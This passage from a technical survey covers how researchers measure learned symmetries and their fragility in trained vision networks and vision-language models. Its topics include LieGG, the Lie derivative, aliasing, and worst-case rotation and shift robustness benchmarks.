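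| Standard | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Extra examples with attachments | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Extra examples and a strong invariance penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong invariance penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Standard, run block by block | 0.00% | 98.1% | 99.5% |

After invariance training, the network made fewer wrong changes to its answers, but it also ignored many attachments that mattered. Its accuracy on unaltered graphs and its response to new edge costs hardly changed. These two checks alone would not have revealed the harm, which appears only in tests with changes that resemble the ones the network learned to ignore.

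The last row shows that this trade-off is avoidable. A block is a part of the graph that stays connected after the removal of any one node, and a one-edge attachment leaves existing blocks unchanged. Running the network on each block separately therefore gives exact invariance to one-edge attachments, apart from rounding. The network can still respond to two-edge attachments, because they merge old and new material into one block. This method requires knowing how the task decomposes, and it works best without invariance training. For the network trained with extra examples and a strong penalty, the method raised the response to two-edge attachments only from 68.9% to 73.4%.

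## Measuring symmetry and fragility in trained networks

A trained image classifier usually has few exact input symmetries beyond those its layers guarantee, such as adding a vector from the first layer's kernel to the input. Most of its other invariances are approximate: turning a photograph by one degree may change the class scores slightly but leave the prediction the same. A single weight matrix doesn't determine these invariances, so researchers measure them on data. Some average over many images, while others search for the worst transformation of each image.

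### Solving for an unknown symmetry

If a function F is invariant to a Lie group, then ∇F(x) · Ax = 0 for every A in the group's Lie algebra (see the section on equivariance theorems). In *LieGG*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022) take F from a trained network and solve this equation for A.

The equation is linear in the entries of A, and each data point x provides one equation, in which Aᵢⱼ has the coefficient xⱼ∂ᵢF(x). The method has three steps:

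1. Compute the trained network's gradient at every data point.
2. Write the coefficients for each point as one row of a matrix E, which has n² columns if the network has n inputs.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of E. The singular vectors with singular values near zero, rearranged as n × n matrices, are approximate solutions for A.

Take F = x₁² + x₂². The point (1, 0) gives A₁₁ = 0, the point (0, 1) gives A₂₂ = 0, and the point (1, 1) then gives A₁₂ + A₂₁ = 0. The solutions are the multiples of the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which generates rotations. Without the third point, there would be too little data to rule out false symmetries, such as a shear that adds a multiple of x₂ to x₁, which changes F at most points.

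For MNIST images, with 784 pixels, A has 614,656 entries, while the 60,000 training images provide at most 60,000 equations. At least 554,656 independent solutions would remain for any network. Moskalev and colleagues therefore restrict A to a 2 × 2 matrix that acts on pixel positions. Its four unknowns cover rotation, scaling, stretching and shearing, but not shifts. The method also assumes a connected group, so it can't detect a symmetry that consists only of reflections or quarter turns.

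The smallest singular value measures how invariant the network is. Its square, divided by the number of data points, is the average squared rate at which the output changes along the best solution. Multiplying F by 10 multiplies this average by 100, so a fair comparison between networks has to account for the scale of their outputs.

On rotated MNIST digits, the method recovered approximate rotations from a two-layer network and a six-layer network with four times as many parameters. The smaller network's transformation also included some scaling and shearing, and neither network was fully invariant. Across networks of 40,000 to 200,000 parameters, more invariant networks tended to be more accurate (the correlation between accuracy and the average squared rate was −0.49). However, some equally accurate networks had learned different degrees of symmetry.

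### Measuring the departure from a known symmetry

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, start from a known transformation. They transform the input by a small amount t, run the network, undo the transformation on the output, and differentiate at t = 0:

Lf(x) = d/dt [exp(−tA) f(exp(tA)x)].

The factor exp(−tA) stands for the matching transformation of the output. For a classifier, this factor is the identity, so Lf(x) becomes ∇f(x) · Ax. For rotations and f(x) = x₁² + 2x₂², Lf(x) is 2x₁x₂, which equals 6 at (3, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs.

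The derivative obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to trace the error to individual layers. If a layer h feeds into the rest of the network f, then

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J(Lh)(x),

where J is the Jacobian of f at h(x). Each layer adds its own error, and later layers magnify or shrink it. Errors from different layers can also cancel, so their sizes needn't add up to the total.

Gruver and colleagues applied this to pretrained models on 100 ImageNet images. In convolutional networks, much of the error under shifts came from downsampling and the nonlinearities. In vision transformers and Mixers (a related design without attention), the patch embedding contributed most, and the rest came fairly evenly from the other nonlinear layers. For a ResNet-50, the breakdown of error was almost the same for rotation and scaling, which suggests a common cause.

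#### Aliasing

They identify this cause as aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the pixel grid turns into a false coarser one. For example, if a row of values alternates between 1 and −1 and a layer keeps every second value, the result is all 1s, but after a shift by one pixel it is all −1s.

Nonlinearities cause aliasing by creating patterns too fine for the pixel grid. A row of 100 pixels can represent waves of up to 50 cycles. Squaring a wave of 30 cycles produces one of 60, which looks exactly like a wave of 40 on this grid. If the image moves half a pixel to the right, this false 40-cycle wave moves three quarters of a pixel to the left. If the image moves a whole pixel to the right, the false wave moves 1.5 pixels to the left. Because the false wave repeats every 2.5 pixels, this is the same as moving one pixel to the right with the image. The error therefore disappears, and tests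 that use only whole-pixel shifts miss it.

#### Learned and built-in equivariance

Across 410 classifiers, more accurate models had smaller equivariance errors. Convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than transformers and Mixers of the same accuracy. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the error more than BlurPool, a filter designed to prevent aliasing during downsampling.

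Large-scale pretraining can also make up for a missing symmetry. After fine-tuning on rotated MNIST, a pretrained vision transformer had an error of 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network and 0.68% for the best equivariant network in the comparison.

### Reading symmetries from noise levels

*Symmetry Fingerprinting with Geometric Learnable Invariants Transformers* (Smets, Bellaard and Wils, 2026) trains a network to discard geometric information it doesn't need, then checks what it discarded. The method requires the paper's own architecture, GLInT, and a list of candidate groups, so it can't identify the symmetries of an arbitrary trained model.

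GLInT represents an MNIST digit as 16 blobs, each with a position, rotation, scale and shape. For each pair, the network receives the second blob's placement relative to the first, which stays the same when the whole picture moves. It also receives the first blob's absolute scale, rotation, shape and position.

During training, the method adds random noise to each quantity and adjusts the noise's strength along with the weights. The loss penalises weak noise, so the noise on a quantity stays weak only if the network's predictions depend on that quantity. If the absolute rotation ends up with strong noise and the other four quantities don't, the network has become nearly invariant only to rotations.

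Smets and colleagues trained GLInT on an unaltered version of MNIST and 11 others, each randomly transformed by a different group. The noise levels indicated the correct group in all 12 cases. Typical noise levels were about 7.4 for the ignored quantities and at most about 0.012 for the rest. However, they transformed the blobs directly, which avoided the errors that arise when software rotates pixels and fits new blobs to them.

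*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) presents a related algorithm that provably recovers an unknown symmetry group from regression data, but it doesn't analyse a trained network.

### What an average can hide

Suppose an attacker can choose among N transformations, and on average each one changes the model's prediction on a fraction a of images. The fraction of images whose prediction the attacker can change is then between a and Na. With 100 transformations and an average failure rate of 1%, the attacker might succeed on anywhere from 1% to 100% of images. If the attacker can choose any rotation angle in a continuous range, the average gives no useful upper limit, because every image could fail in its own tiny interval of angles.

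The local equivariance error can also mask a few very sensitive images. For a network with one output, a value of 0.01 could mean that the derivative is 0.1 at every image, or that it is 1 at one image in a hundred and 0 at the others. Since the derivative describes only infinitesimal transformations, it also can't detect a jump in the output at a rotation of five degrees.

### Searching for the worst rotation or shift

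Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced ManiFool, an early worst-case measure of invariance, in 2017. It uses gradients to move an image step by step along the surface formed by its transformed versions until the prediction changes. The distance travelled measures how invariant the network is at that image.

Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods often miss the worst rotation or shift. Because the attack has only three parameters (an angle and two shifts), it can try a grid of values instead. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) uses this attack with 31 angles of up to 30 degrees and five shifts of up to three pixels along each axis, or 775 combinations. A grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

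Their defence extends adversarial training. For each training image x, it tries ten random transformations, keeps the worst one, x′, and minimises

loss(f(x′), y) + λD(f(x′), f(x)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Network and training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, worst case |
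|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Ordinary, random rotations and shifts | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Ordinary, adversarial with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |
| Equivariant, standard | 93.39% | 16.85% | 96.07% | 25.12% |
| Equivariant, random rotations | 93.08% | 71.64% | 95.05% | 84.9% |

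The equivariant network has quarter turns, reflections and shifts built in, but no rotation between 0 and 30 degrees, so its poor result after standard training isn't surprising. When trained with random rotations, it had better worst-case results on both datasets than the ordinary network trained with random rotations and shifts. Part of that difference may come from its greater depth (44 layers against 32). The comparison doesn't include an equivariant network trained with the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the two approaches work better together.

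Yang and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, spatial robustness needn't reduce ordinary accuracy. The proof assumes that images divide into non-overlapping sets of transformed copies and that the copies in each set share a label distribution. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way don't divide images like this, because the ranges around two slightly rotated copies partly overlap. In the experiments, the penalised network was slightly more accurate than the standard one on unaltered SVHN images and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10.

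### Shifts in large vision models

When a camera turns slightly, one edge of the scene leaves the picture and new content enters at the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitate this by cutting slightly different 224 × 224 crops from a 256 × 256 image. They measure how often the predicted class stays the same after a random shift, and how often it stays the same after the worst shift:

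| Model | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |
| AFC | 99.05% | 97.28% | 96.57% | 87.67% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on huge image collections, while AFC is a convolutional network with built-in invariance to circular shifts. That invariance is of limited use here because a realistic shift replaces some of the pixels and so isn't in the circular shift group.

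The features inside these models are less stable than the predicted classes. Shifman and Weiss used each image's features to find the most similar of 1,300 images in the same class. For DINOv2, the match stayed the same for 84.77% of images after a random one-pixel shift, but for only 62.42% after the worst one-pixel shift. This instability matters for users who build other applications on the features.

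Their remedy scores every smaller crop of an image with a fixed formula and classifies only the highest-scoring crop. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest. With this method, DINOv2 kept its predicted class under the worst one-pixel shift for 98.78% of images, and its accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43%. Like other forms of canonicalisation, the method can change its output abruptly, for example when the highest-scoring crop moves out of the image.

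For circular shifts, *Alias-Free ViT* confirms that whole-pixel tests can miss aliasing. An earlier method that picks downsampling positions based on the image's content kept a small transformer's predictions unchanged under 100% of whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5% of half-pixel shifts. The alias-free version kept them unchanged under 99.2% of whole-pixel shifts and 98.7% of half-pixel shifts. It also replaces standard attention with a form that compares feature channels by summing over all positions, and a circular shift doesn't change such a sum.

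#### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show the same gap between average and worst case. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested several models with circular shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30 degrees either way. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, ran similar tests on newer models:

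| Model | Change | Altered copies with a new answer | Images with at least one new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Shift | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | Rotation | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shift | 7% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rotation | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |

The rows for Qwen3-VL-2B come from a different benchmark. Some of the new answers after rotation may be correct, because rotating a picture can change the correct answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. A small circular shift rarely changes the correct answer.

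Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. When Wani and colleagues shifted images, 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable, which differs from the trend Gruver and colleagues found for classifiers. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other.

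### Invariance away from the data

A built-in invariance, such as giving the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy, holds for every input, but a learned one may hold only for inputs similar to the training data. Azulay and Weiss make this distinction between full and partial invariance in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018).

Suppose all the data lie on the circle |x| = 1, and a network has learned

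f(x) = |x|² + (|x|² − 1)²x₁.

On the circle, the second term and its gradient are both zero, so LieGG and the Lie derivative would indicate perfect rotation invariance. Off the circle, a half turn takes (2, 0) to (−2, 0), but f changes from 22 to −14.

Real networks show a milder version of this. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and even larger errors on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers, even though convolutional networks are designed to handle shifts.

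DINOv2 has learned to handle shifts much better than rotations. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests whether its features move with the image by having a simple classifier use them to outline objects. The average overlap between the predicted and correct regions was 0.762 on unaltered images, 0.760 after a circular shift, and 0.456 after a quarter turn.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked vision-language models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.00% of rotated photographs but only 84.83% of rotated sketches, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85.33% and 73.17%. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity and to the amount of recognisable content. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 recognised 70.19% of rotated characters from 50 handwritten scripts, many of them rare, but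 only 53.42% of rotated Times New Roman letters. The task requires a model to recognise a rotation explicitly, so a model could fail it and still classify both pictures correctly.

Built-in symmetry can break too. *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, a 2023 workshop paper, showed that changing the input size by a single pixel can make an exactly equivariant network only approximately equivariant. For example, a layer that keeps every second position in a row of five keeps positions 1, 3 and 5, whether or not the row is reversed. In a row of four, it keeps positions 1 and 3, but if the row is reversed, it keeps the original positions 4 and 2. The approximately equivariant networks did significantly worse on transformations missing from their training data.

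### Pixel noise needs its own test

For a classifier with one output, the Lie derivative can be written as

∇f(x) · Ax = ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖Ax‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the direction in which the image starts to move. Robustness to small pixel noise depends on the full length of the gradient and on the margin. A small Lie derivative can come from a short gradient, which helps against noise, or from a long gradient that happens to be nearly perpendicular to Ax, which doesn't. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/55.

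The classifier sign(sin(K|x|²)) from the section on equivariance theorems is an extreme case. The function sin(K|x|²) has a Lie derivative of zero for every rotation, but when K is large, tiny perturbations change the prediction.

Measuring both kinds of robustness on the same network avoids this problem. Dumont and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues, and Singla and colleagues (in their padding experiment) did this, and found that networks more stable under rotations or shifts were either not significantly more robust to pixel noise or less robust to it. In the padding experiment, the network with higher shift consistency was easier to attack, so measuring shift consistency alone would have been misleading.
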